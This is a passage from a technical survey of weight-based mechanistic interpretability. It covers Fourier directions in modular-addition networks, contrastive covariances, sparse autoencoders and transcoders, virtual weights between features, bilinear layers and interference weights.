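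Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of cosines and sines at 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that only six of these frequencies are significant in the embedding matrix. They also projected the output side of W_U W_out, the 113 × 512 matrix from neurons to logits, onto the cosines and sines. Five frequencies account for nearly all of this matrix, leaving a remainder with less than 0.55 percent of its Frobenius norm. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, therefore replace 113 rows. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the connection to the logits can be described with a single frequency, so two numbers per neuron are enough.

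The waves also explain how the model adds. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the inputs a and b. The attention and MLP layers multiply and combine them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output matrices then give each possible answer c a logit that contains

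cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

At the correct answer, this cosine equals 1 for every frequency. At other answers, the five waves are mostly out of phase and partly cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

Nanda and colleagues tested the ten directions by removing them from the neurons' activations. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73). When they kept only these ten directions, the loss fell to half its original value. The directions are therefore necessary and sufficient at that point in the model, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses them than a sparse pattern in the weights.

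The approach depends on knowing which mathematics to try. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no known formula from which a researcher could derive the directions. Even for modular addition, the right mathematics can vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

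Similar waves occur in pretrained language models. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that MLP layers mainly use low frequencies to approximate the size of the sum, while attention layers mainly use high frequencies to compute properties such as whether the sum is even. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models a number's representation as a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Both papers describe activations rather than weights, but they suggest directions to try on a large model's weights.

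### Directions from labelled contrasts

Most concepts have no token or formula of their own, but a researcher can often write texts that differ only in the concept. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use such contrasts to find out why a head attends to one token instead of another.

Suppose queries and keys both contain two independent features, z and y, each with an average of zero. Either feature may have several dimensions. The query is q = Q₁z + Q₂y, where the matrices Q₁ and Q₂ determine how the features appear in queries. For each query, take one key in which z matches and one in which it has another value, z′. The second feature has the same value, ỹ, in both keys:

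k⁺ = K₁z + K₂ỹ, k⁻ = K₁z′ + K₂ỹ.

The contrastive covariance is the average of qk⁺ᵀ minus the average of qk⁻ᵀ. Writing E for the average over many examples, we get

ΔC = E[q(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ] = Q₁ E[z(z − z′)ᵀ] K₁ᵀ.

The terms with ỹ cancel because they are the same in both keys. The term with y averages to zero because y is independent of z and z′, which leaves only the feature in the contrast.

The rank of ΔC shows how many dimensions the feature has, and its singular vectors span the feature's subspaces in the queries and keys. Lee and colleagues set the rank to the number of singular values needed to reach 99 percent of the squared Frobenius norm. They apply SVD to a matrix that contains only the labelled feature, so they know which feature the singular vectors represent before inspecting them.

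If z and y are each 1 or −1 and appear on separate axes, then q = (z, y), k⁺ = (z, ỹ) and k⁻ = (−z, ỹ). The difference between the keys is (2z, 0), and ΔC has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). ΔC therefore has rank one, and its left and right singular vectors both point along the first axis.

Unlike the token method, this one requires running the model. It still gives a reading of the weights, because the subspace picks out a part of the QK matrix. If the columns of U span the feature's subspace in the queries and P = UUᵀ, then the feature contributes

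qᵀPk = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ P W_K) x_j

to the attention score, leaving aside the rotation by position in models such as Llama.

Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on artificial data with known features. The method recovered the right ranks as long as the features' total dimension did not exceed the head's. When it did, the head stored the features in superposition and the recovered ranks were wrong.

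Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B pick out items of a requested category from a list. In these heads, the contrasts for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each had rank one. This may be partly due to the design, because each contrast keeps the requested category fixed. If the query hardly varies, the contrast ΔC is close to one average query times one difference between keys, which always has rank one.

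Lee and colleagues also gave the model lists such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z" and asked for the box with the jam. An attention head can find that box by the jam's place in the list or by the word "jam". To isolate the effect of place, they always asked about the same object, shuffled the list and contrasted the box in the matching place with the others. To isolate the effect of the word, they contrasted the boxes of two different objects. Place in the list had rank 2 or 3, and the object's identity had rank 9 or 10.

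To test these subspaces, they swapped two tokens' coordinates within the subspace and measured how much attention moved from one token to the other. Swapping coordinates in the five-dimensional category space moved much more of the attention than in a random five-dimensional space, but not all of it. For the boxes, swapping coordinates in either the place or the identity subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it, while swaps in random subspaces had a negligible effect. They ran the same tests on Qwen 3-4B and published the results as plots, without stating ranks or percentages.

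Attention scores are linear in the query, so Lee and colleagues could also split each score into a part from place, a part from identity and a remainder. They show this for one text and one head in Llama, where a visible part of the scores remains unexplained. They give no average over many texts or heads, so we don't know how much these features leave unexplained in general. The split revealed that the place component added to the score of a wrong box, an error that softmax might have hidden.

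### Does the model use the direction?

A large value of bᵀWa shows that the matrix would turn an input along a into an output with a large component along b. But the model may never supply that input, later layers may make no use of b, or another head may cancel the output. In the modular addition network, the embedding contains six frequencies but later layers make significant use of only five, so someone who read the embedding alone would have counted all six as part of the algorithm.

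Yamagiwa and colleagues found something similar for a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which earlier work had identified as a backup for the mover head. They looked for the tokens whose vectors lie most fully in the space the head can write to, and many of these concern politics. But when they collected the head's output on ordinary web text, they could not confirm that the head makes political words more likely.

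We also need to know how large a projection would be by chance. For random directions in a stream of 768 dimensions, the typical size of bᵀWa is ‖W‖_F / 768. If a head has 64 singular values of 5, then ‖W‖_F is 40 and the typical size is about 0.05. A projection of 0.5 is then about ten times the typical size, although it is only a tenth of the largest possible value. With enough comparisons, some projections will be this large or nearly so by chance. If the entries of an expanded matrix followed a normal distribution, about five of its 2.5 billion entries would exceed six times the typical size.

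Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because trained weights and activations are concentrated in some parts of the residual stream. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that their formula for random subspaces gave the wrong spread even for the pairs of weight matrices it fit best, and they recommend a baseline built from the model's own weights. For relations between tokens, a researcher could shuffle the pairs and compare "France" and "Paris" with "France" and "Cairo", which changes the relation but keeps the same kinds of tokens.

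Neither comparison shows that the model uses the direction. Showing this requires an intervention, such as removing the component along the direction, keeping only that component, or swapping it between two inputs. The best experiments also measure performance on tasks that the intervention should not affect, as Elhelo and Geva did with other relations.

A more basic weakness is that the method finds only what the researcher looked for. A head that scores highly for capitals may have ten other functions that nobody tested. Elhelo and Geva found additional functions in every head that earlier work had labelled. They also tried to find functions without a list of relations. For each head, they selected the 30 tokens whose vectors its OV matrix stretches most and asked GPT-4o to describe what the head turns them into. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62 percent of the heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia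 6.9B, including one head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80 percent of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. This approach is still limited to functions that can be expressed as pairs of tokens.

Measuring what the chosen directions leave out is a more general check. In the modular addition network, the directions account for almost all of the output matrix, so no major function of that matrix can be missing from the analysis. The unexplained scores in Llama could contain any number of other features.

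The choice of labelled contrast also determines what counts as the feature. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, show this in the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where the model has to continue a range of years with a later year. Earlier researchers had contrasted these texts with ones whose first year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the important heads were just as active on those texts, because the answer still has to be greater than 01. The heads became less important when the year ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita studied activations, but a covariance built on the 01 contrast would risk subtracting the feature it was supposed to isolate. Repeating the analysis with a second, differently worded contrast is an easy safeguard.

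Token directions fit early layers badly, as token labels did for singular vectors. GPT-4o recognised patterns in 60 to 96 percent of heads in the middle and upper layers, but only 20 to 60 percent in the early and last layers. The input to a middle layer can differ from any token's embedding, so some researchers pass the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before projecting them. Elhelo and Geva instead checked whether scores from single-token names also predicted the heads' output for names of several tokens. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was about as high as for single-token names, or higher.

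Testing directions on names that were not used to choose them is useful more generally, because a direction can fit its examples without representing the concept. For position in the list, Lee and colleagues tested the subspace on objects they had never asked about while constructing it.

When feature directions overlap, the part of the attention score assigned to each can depend on the order in which a researcher removes them. For example, a query of (3, 4) and a key of (1, 1) give a score of 7. If the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the query lies entirely along the second, so removing that direction first assigns it all 7 and leaves nothing for the first. Starting with the first direction instead assigns 3 to it and 4.48 to the second, leaving −0.48 unexplained. Lee and colleagues remove place before identity because place has fewer dimensions, so any overlap counts towards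 place.

In this example, fitting both directions at once gives the right answer, five units of the second direction and none of the first. But a joint fit isn't unique if there are more directions than dimensions, and it can still attribute a component to the wrong feature if the right one is missing from the list. Changing only the part of one feature that is perpendicular to the others is a stricter test, though it will underestimate a feature that overlaps heavily with them.

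Finally, one direction may be too few. Each frequency in modular addition needs a cosine and a sine, and projecting only onto the cosine gives zero for a number a quarter of the way round the circle. The helix in larger models needs up to nine directions, and the identity of an object in Llama needs nine or ten. For such concepts, a researcher has to project onto a subspace and compare it with random subspaces of the same dimension, since a larger subspace captures more by chance. In the small heads Lee and colleagues studied, exchanging random subspaces of the key moved more attention as their dimension approached that of the head, because the exchange then replaced almost the entire key.

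## Sparse dictionaries and the weights between their features

Projection requires a list of directions, but nobody has one for most of what a large model represents. A sparse dictionary is a list of directions that researchers learn from the model's activations. It can contain many more directions than the space has dimensions, and they don't have to be perpendicular.

The example of three features in a plane, where SVD returned an arbitrary perpendicular pair, shows why this helps. Suppose we record the activations h while one feature is active at a time, and look for unit vectors that describe each h with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. This sum is always at least the length of h, and equals it only if h lies along one of the vectors. A dictionary containing w₁, w₂ and w₃ reaches this minimum for every h. Describing w₂ with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes coefficients of −0.5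 and 0.87, whose absolute values add up to 1.37 instead of 1. Searching for sparse descriptions therefore finds the three feature directions, which no pair of singular vectors can do.

The disadvantage is that the directions no longer come from the matrix, so someone has to run the model on a great deal of text to find them before reading the weights along them.

### Autoencoders and transcoders

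A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one place in the model. For an activation vector x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each feature i has an encoder vector e_i, which is a row of W_enc and determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector d_i, which is a column of W_dec and is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. The ReLU matters because it suppresses interference. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rare features stored in a single dimension, where every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly. Training minimises

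‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the activations and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

An SAE describes what the model represents before or after an MLP layer, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Connecting a feature before the layer with one after it means tracing through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one on the other depends on the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment in which a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would still activate it in another text.

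They therefore replace the layer itself. A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE, but x is the MLP layer's input and the target is the layer's output:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec, loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The result is a wider MLP layer in which few neurons are active at once. A cross-layer transcoder goes further and gives each feature one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. The predicted output of MLP layer l is then

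ŷ^l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} z^k,

so one feature can stand for something that the original model builds up over several layers.

In tests so far, transcoders, which imitate a layer, have not produced worse features than SAEs, which describe its output. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from each in Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's interpretable. When they put each dictionary's output into the model, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs at equal sparsity, though they had chosen the learning rate to suit the transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) repeats the comparison in an image-generating model, with identical training for both, and reports that transcoders did about as well or slightly better in all six settings.

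### The weight between two features

Take a feature s in an early transcoder and a feature t in a later one. If we replace the early MLP layer with its transcoder, the residual stream that the later layer reads contains Σ_s z_s d_s, and the number that enters feature t's ReLU is

e_t · x′ + b_t = Σ_s z_s (d_s · e_t) + everything else.

Leaving aside normalisation, feature s therefore contributes

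z_s × (d_s · e_t).

Dunefsky and colleagues call z_s the input-dependent factor, because it changes with the text, and d_s · e_t the input-invariant factor, because it is fixed once the transcoders are trained. The input-invariant factor is the virtual weight between the two features. It equals the projection bᵀWa with W set to the identity, since the stream passes from one layer to the next unchanged.

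Suppose d_s = (0.6, 0.8) and e_t = (2, 1). The virtual weight is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so feature s contributes 6 when its activation is 3. Feature t then has an activation of 2 if everything else contributes −4, but stays at zero if everything else contributes −8. The virtual weight gives only the contribution per unit of feature s's activation, and whether feature t becomes active also depends on the rest of the input. Many newer dictionaries keep the k most active features at each position and set the others to zero, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that the formula then holds only for features among those k.

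Similarly, the dot product of a token's embedding with e_t is the token's direct effect on feature t. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Eastern European surnames. The product of the unembedding and d_s shows which tokens feature s promotes.

### Feature pairs in attention heads

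A feature can also act through an attention head on a later position. If feature s is active at position j and the head attends to it from position i, its contribution to feature t at position i is

A_ij × z_s × (e_tᵀ W_OV d_s).

The last factor again comes from the weights alone. The attention weight A_ij does not, and Dunefsky and colleagues take it from the run as given. To explain it, we can write the stream at both positions as a sum of features. The attention score then contains one term for every pair,

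z_a × z_b × (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b),

with feature a at the current position and feature b at the earlier one. If 50 features are active at each position, the score has 2,500 such terms. A single head may also do several jobs, or share one with other heads.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, deal with the sharing by replacing the attention layer, much as a transcoder replaces the MLP layer. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) has thousands of heads. Each reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o, so its OV matrix has rank one. The activation of a head at position i is

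z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j),

and the layer adds up z_i w_o over the most active heads only. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 in each layer, with 64 active per token. In Llama 3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace 32, with 128 active.

He and colleagues wanted the QK matrices to have rank one too, but performance fell sharply when they reduced the dimension. They kept the original dimension and saved parameters by having groups of 64 heads in Pythia (128 in Llama) share one QK matrix. Such a group is almost an ordinary head with sparsity imposed on its value coordinates. Even with this sharing, a Lorsa layer for Pythia has 18 million parameters, compared with 2.25 million in the layer it replaces.

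One Lorsa head in Pythia is an induction head for the single word "you". When the current token is a word such as "with", "thank" or "do", the head attends to an earlier "you" that came after the same word. It then writes a direction that makes the model predict "you". This is the induction mechanism from the two-layer model, written as pairs of features. Two ordinary heads in layer 5 contribute about equally to this behavior, so studying either one alone would not have revealed it. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to several ordinary heads in this way.

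For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. He and colleagues found such heads by removing heads and watching the output, so the weights weren't their only evidence. In automated tests of how well a description predicts activations, Lorsa heads scored higher than SAE features in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and the same in 15.

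### What researchers have read from feature weights

Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. In nine case studies, they used activations and weights but identified texts and tokens only by number. One feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small received strong contributions from features at the current token and at several earlier ones. The weights from the vocabulary to those earlier features pointed to a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

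They also returned to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, following the strongest virtual weights from first-layer features, through one head in layer 9, to the relevant features in the layer 10 MLP. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens for those first-layer features, although only 100 of the vocabulary's 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. When fewer than 24 units were kept in that MLP, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance much worse, apparently because it raised all years equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original model's performance.

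*WeightLens*, a method from *Circuit Insights*, automates the reading for whole dictionaries. It goes through the layers from first to last:

1. It multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix and keeps the tokens whose scores are outliers, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average depending on the model.
2. It finds earlier features whose virtual weights to this one are outliers, and adds the tokens that describe them.
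3. It runs the model on the candidates and keeps those that do activate the feature.

At least one token survived for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The third step means that the descriptions don't come purely from weights, but the method needs no dataset and no language model to write them. On a sample of about 250 features per layer, texts that a language model wrote from these descriptions activated the features at least as well as texts it wrote from activation-based descriptions. The activation-based descriptions covered more of what activates a feature. For example, a feature may respond to the token "apologize" on its own and to much else in context, and WeightLens would find only the token.

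WeightLens fails mostly in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where most features depend on context. In layer 12 of Gemma, only about 6 features are active at a time, yet few of them have a token-based description. Activation-based descriptions of the features WeightLens failed on were also poor, so these features may be hard to describe by any method.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, applied cross-layer transcoders to three image models, each with 6,144 features per dictionary. Because a feature writes to several layers, its virtual weight to a later feature t adds up every decoder vector that reaches t:

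w_{s→t} = (Σ_l d_s^l) · e_t.

They multiplied each weight by how often the two features are active together, since large weights often connect features that hardly ever are. To get from the full graph to one class of images, they started from the last-layer features most active on that class and followed the largest weights backwards. They then replaced the activations of the ten top-ranked earlier features with their averages and measured accuracy on 50 classes from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs:

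| Model | Nothing removed | Random features | Ranked by raw weight | Ranked by co-activation | Ranked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Features chosen using the raw weights alone are more important than those chosen at random or by co-activation. Combining the weights with co-activation works much better than using either alone, but it requires images as well as weights. Removing random features from CLIP raised its accuracy by 0.06, so small differences in the table mean little. Chen and colleagues also traced circuits for individual images, and report that editing these circuits beat earlier methods by 11 percent on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds.

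### Bilinear layers

All of these results describe a stand-in for the MLP layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, propose building models whose MLP layers can be read directly. Many current models use gated layers, where each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out that function. Neuron a computes

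(w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀ (w_a v_aᵀ) x.

The layer's output along any direction u is a weighted sum of its neurons, so it also has the form xᵀQx, where the matrix Q depends only on u and the weights. If x is a sum of features Σ_s z_s d_s, the output is

Σ_s Σ_r z_s z_r (d_sᵀ Q d_r).

Each pair of features has a fixed weight, and these weights describe the layer exactly. The only approximation is in writing x as a sum of features.

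Replacing Q with the average of Q and its transpose doesn't change xᵀQx. That average is symmetric, so it has perpendicular unit-length eigenvectors v_k with real eigenvalues λ_k, and the output is Σ_k λ_k (v_k · x)². Suppose a neuron takes inputs of 0 or 1 and computes x₁x₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Its Q has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), with eigenvalue 0.5 for (0.71, 0.71) and −0.5 for (0.71, −0.71). For the input (1, 0), the two terms are 0.25 and −0.25 and cancel. For (1, 1), they are 1 and 0.

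Pearce and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. One output feature activates on words such as "not" and makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely. In its Q, the weights between negation features and negative-sentiment features are large and positive, while the weights within each group are small. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. At positions where the feature is active, the activation computed from only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.76 with the real one. They picked this example by hand, but in three models most output features reached a correlation above 0.75 with two eigenvectors.

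A small image classifier needs no dictionary because each output direction corresponds to a class. The leading eigenvectors for handwritten digits look like pen strokes. Without running the model or training anything, Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that make the model misread a digit when added to the image.

The change of architecture has a modest cost, at least in small models. They trained six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters with three kinds of MLP layer. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated layers with a nonlinear function, and SwiGLU is the one in Llama. The table shows the loss:

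| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

A SwiGLU model needed 6 percent less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. An existing model can also be converted to bilinear layers by gradually removing the nonlinear function during further training. After 400 million tokens, the loss of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training, and the gap was still shrinking. These tests don't show how much worse bilinear layers would make a frontier model. Deep models with bilinear layers also still need dictionaries, because a researcher has to choose the output directions u. Because eigenvectors are perpendicular, they can mix features, just as singular vectors can.

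### What a dictionary can miss

The sparsity penalty alone guarantees that a dictionary reconstructs its target imperfectly. If a single feature has strength t and its decoder vector has length one, minimising (t − z)² + λz gives z = t − λ/2, so the dictionary underestimates the feature by λ/2. Larger errors arise when the dictionary has no direction for something the layer does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes each transcoder's error in its circuits as a separate node, which shows how much the error contributes to a prediction. But the error has no label and no fixed decoder vector, so a table of virtual weights between features omits it, and a reader can't tell from the table that anything is missing.

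A dictionary may also split one feature of the model into several. He and colleagues list three Lorsa heads in layer 6 of Pythia for abbreviations in brackets. Someone who counted connections would find three mechanisms, each with its own virtual weights, where the model may have one. Larger dictionaries can split features further, so the number of features in a dictionary is weak evidence of the number in the model. In *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024), a shorter account of their work, Pearce and colleagues suggest that eigenvectors partly solve the problem, because they show what the fragments have in common.

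The dictionary's contents depend on how it was trained. A property that never occurs in the training texts can't get a direction, which weakens the case for using weights to find rare behaviour. The length of training also matters, sometimes in ways that the usual measures don't show. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last. Reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation between a feature and its two-eigenvector approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Someone who stopped early would have concluded that the layer's weights have no simple structure. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

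The most serious problem for reading weights is that a transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it the same way. Suppose an MLP layer outputs x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training text. A transcoder that outputs x₂ then has no error. But its encoder vector points along x₂, so its virtual weights connect it to the earlier features that raise x₂, and those features have no effect on the real layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's during training. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. In the example it is (1, 0) for the layer and (0, 1) for the transcoder, so the penalty would rule out this solution.

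### Neurons in disguise

Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons, the units that transcoders were meant to replace. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models have gated MLP layers. A strongly active gated neuron computes roughly the product of two linear functions, (g · x)(u · x). As in the bilinear example, this product is the difference of two squares, one along u + g and one along u − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative outputs, and treat u + g and u − g as their encoder vectors. A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same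 neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features form a visibly separate cluster.

In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features make up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37.1 percent for the largest. But they are active far more often than other features and account for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all activations. They are much less common in the early layers.

Neuron features also make up most of the features that reappear when a transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their random starting point, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features, roughly 30 percent had a close match in the other dictionary, and more than three quarters of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 2 percent had a match, so the number of matched features grew only from 9,800 to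 22,000 while the dictionary grew about thirtyfold.

Comparing Jacobians gives more direct evidence of whether the transcoder computes as the layer does. The transcoder's agreement with the real layer was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that two Jacobians point the same way. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, which is well short of a full description, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. By this measure, most of the virtual weights in the dictionary lead to or from features whose computation barely resembles the layer's.

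Shabalin and Piotrowski then dropped the transcoders, kept only the most active neurons at each position, and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. This reconstructed the layer's output less accurately than a transcoder but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Part of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on predictions. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because training the linear map took the predictions into account, which the usual transcoder loss doesn't.

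The share of neuron features depends partly on the training method. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent, and training reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same loss but differ in most of their features. In one kind of transcoder, the non-neuron features had stayed fairly close to their random starting point. In a second kind, most of them had moved, and a substantial number recurred between runs, which Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain. Their Jacobian tests cover only this second kind, and only small changes to the input. They also studied almost only dense models, whereas most open frontier models divide each MLP layer into many separate experts.

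The result does not make neurons easy to interpret. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly less so over their whole range. Transcoders also have directions for specific things that no single neuron represents. In a test of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself for 75.6 percent of phrases, while the best neuron was for almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, but none of them represents "red". The transcoder has features that represent "red", each a mixture of two to four neurons.

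## Interference weights: large connections that do not help the model

The virtual weights between a dictionary's features could be misleading even if the dictionary contained exactly the features a model uses and computed every layer just as the model does. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, we know the feature directions exactly, but the six off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are −0.5, when they should be 0 for a network that only copies its inputs.

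These entries have no effect when one feature is active, and they halve both outputs when two are equally active. Six of the nine connections are therefore useless or harmful, although they are half as strong as the three real ones. A better dictionary can't remove them, because each one is the dot product of two true feature directions, and three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular.

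In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah describes the general problem as weight superposition. Let x_j be the direction of feature j in one layer, y_i the direction of feature i in a later layer, and w*_ij the ideal weight from j to i. If the model stores all the ideal weights in one matrix, then roughly

W = Σ_ij w*_ij y_i x_jᵀ.

Now read the connection from feature l to feature k:

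y_kᵀ W x_l = Σ_ij w*_ij (y_k · y_i)(x_j · x_l).

The sum includes the ideal weight w*_kl and a fraction of every other ideal weight whose features overlap with k and l. For example, if an ideal weight of 5 connects two features that overlap with l by 0.4 and with k by 0.3, it adds 0.6 to the reading, even if l and k are unrelated. Olah notes that interference between weights can be helpful, whereas interference between features always seems harmful.

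### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. One definition compares the observed virtual weights U with ideal weights, which the network would have if it didn't need to compress its features:

interference = U − U_ideal.

The other removes a single virtual weight and measures the change in loss:

ΔL(U_ij) = loss without U_ij − loss with U_ij.

By this definition, a weight is interference if ΔL is zero or negative.

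The two definitions agree in the triangle. Removing a −0.5 entry never makes an output worse, and when two features are active it restores one of them from 0.5 to 1. The definitions disagree if a diagonal weight has shrunk to 0.8 during training. Comparing it with the ideal weight of 1 gives an interference of −0.2, but under the loss test the whole 0.8 is real because removing it would increase the loss.

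In theory, a researcher could find the ideal weights by training the expanded network further, with a separate number for each virtual weight. Olah and colleagues warn that the expanded network has much more capacity than the original, so it might learn connections that the original never had, or change what its features mean. For the loss test, researchers cannot remove a single virtual weight from the model itself. A virtual weight is a product of matrices, so changing the model's parameters to set one virtual weight to zero generally changes many others.

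Olah and colleagues trained a toy model twice, from different random starting points, to see what interference weights look like. The model had 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature was active on 2 percent of inputs. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Longer training made the real weights agree perfectly. The interference weights became more structured but still differed between the copies. Researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern in the weights from features to logits in two one-layer language models, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

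The features in this toy model are independent. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features that never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense because interference between two features does no damage if they are never active at the same time. Some of the largest weights in a model may therefore connect unrelated features.

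Some interference weights can be as large as some real ones, so ignoring small weights does not always remove them. Olah and colleagues showed this in a second kind of toy model, which passes 128 features through 16 dimensions and learns the function ReLU(Ax − 0.1), where A is a random matrix with mostly zero entries. However, they had to search for settings that produced this overlap in size along with the other patterns they wanted, and the combination disappeared when they trained the model to convergence. We therefore can't infer from this experiment how often size is misleading in a language model.

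### Weighting connections by use

Both definitions are impractical for large models. A dictionary of 30 million features has about 4.5 × 10^14 pairs. Storing their virtual weights at two bytes each would take about 900 terabytes, and finding the ideal weights would require training all of them on a large amount of text. The loss test doesn't require storing the weights, but each one has to be tested separately.

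Tracing a circuit on a single prompt avoids most of the problem, because the circuit can include only features that are active on that prompt. Olah and colleagues say this was their main reason for studying such circuits. To describe the whole model, researchers need another way to discount weights that never matter, such as recording which features are active together.

Let a_s and a_t be the activations of an earlier feature s and a later feature t, and let V_st be their virtual weight. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which comes from the work of Dunefsky and colleagues, is

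ERA_st = E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)] V_st,

where E is an average over a large sample of text and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when feature t is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average amount that s contributes to t through the residual stream, counting only the positions where t is active. Researchers at Anthropic adopted it in 2025 and added a target-weighted version (TWERA):

TWERA_st = (E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]) V_st.

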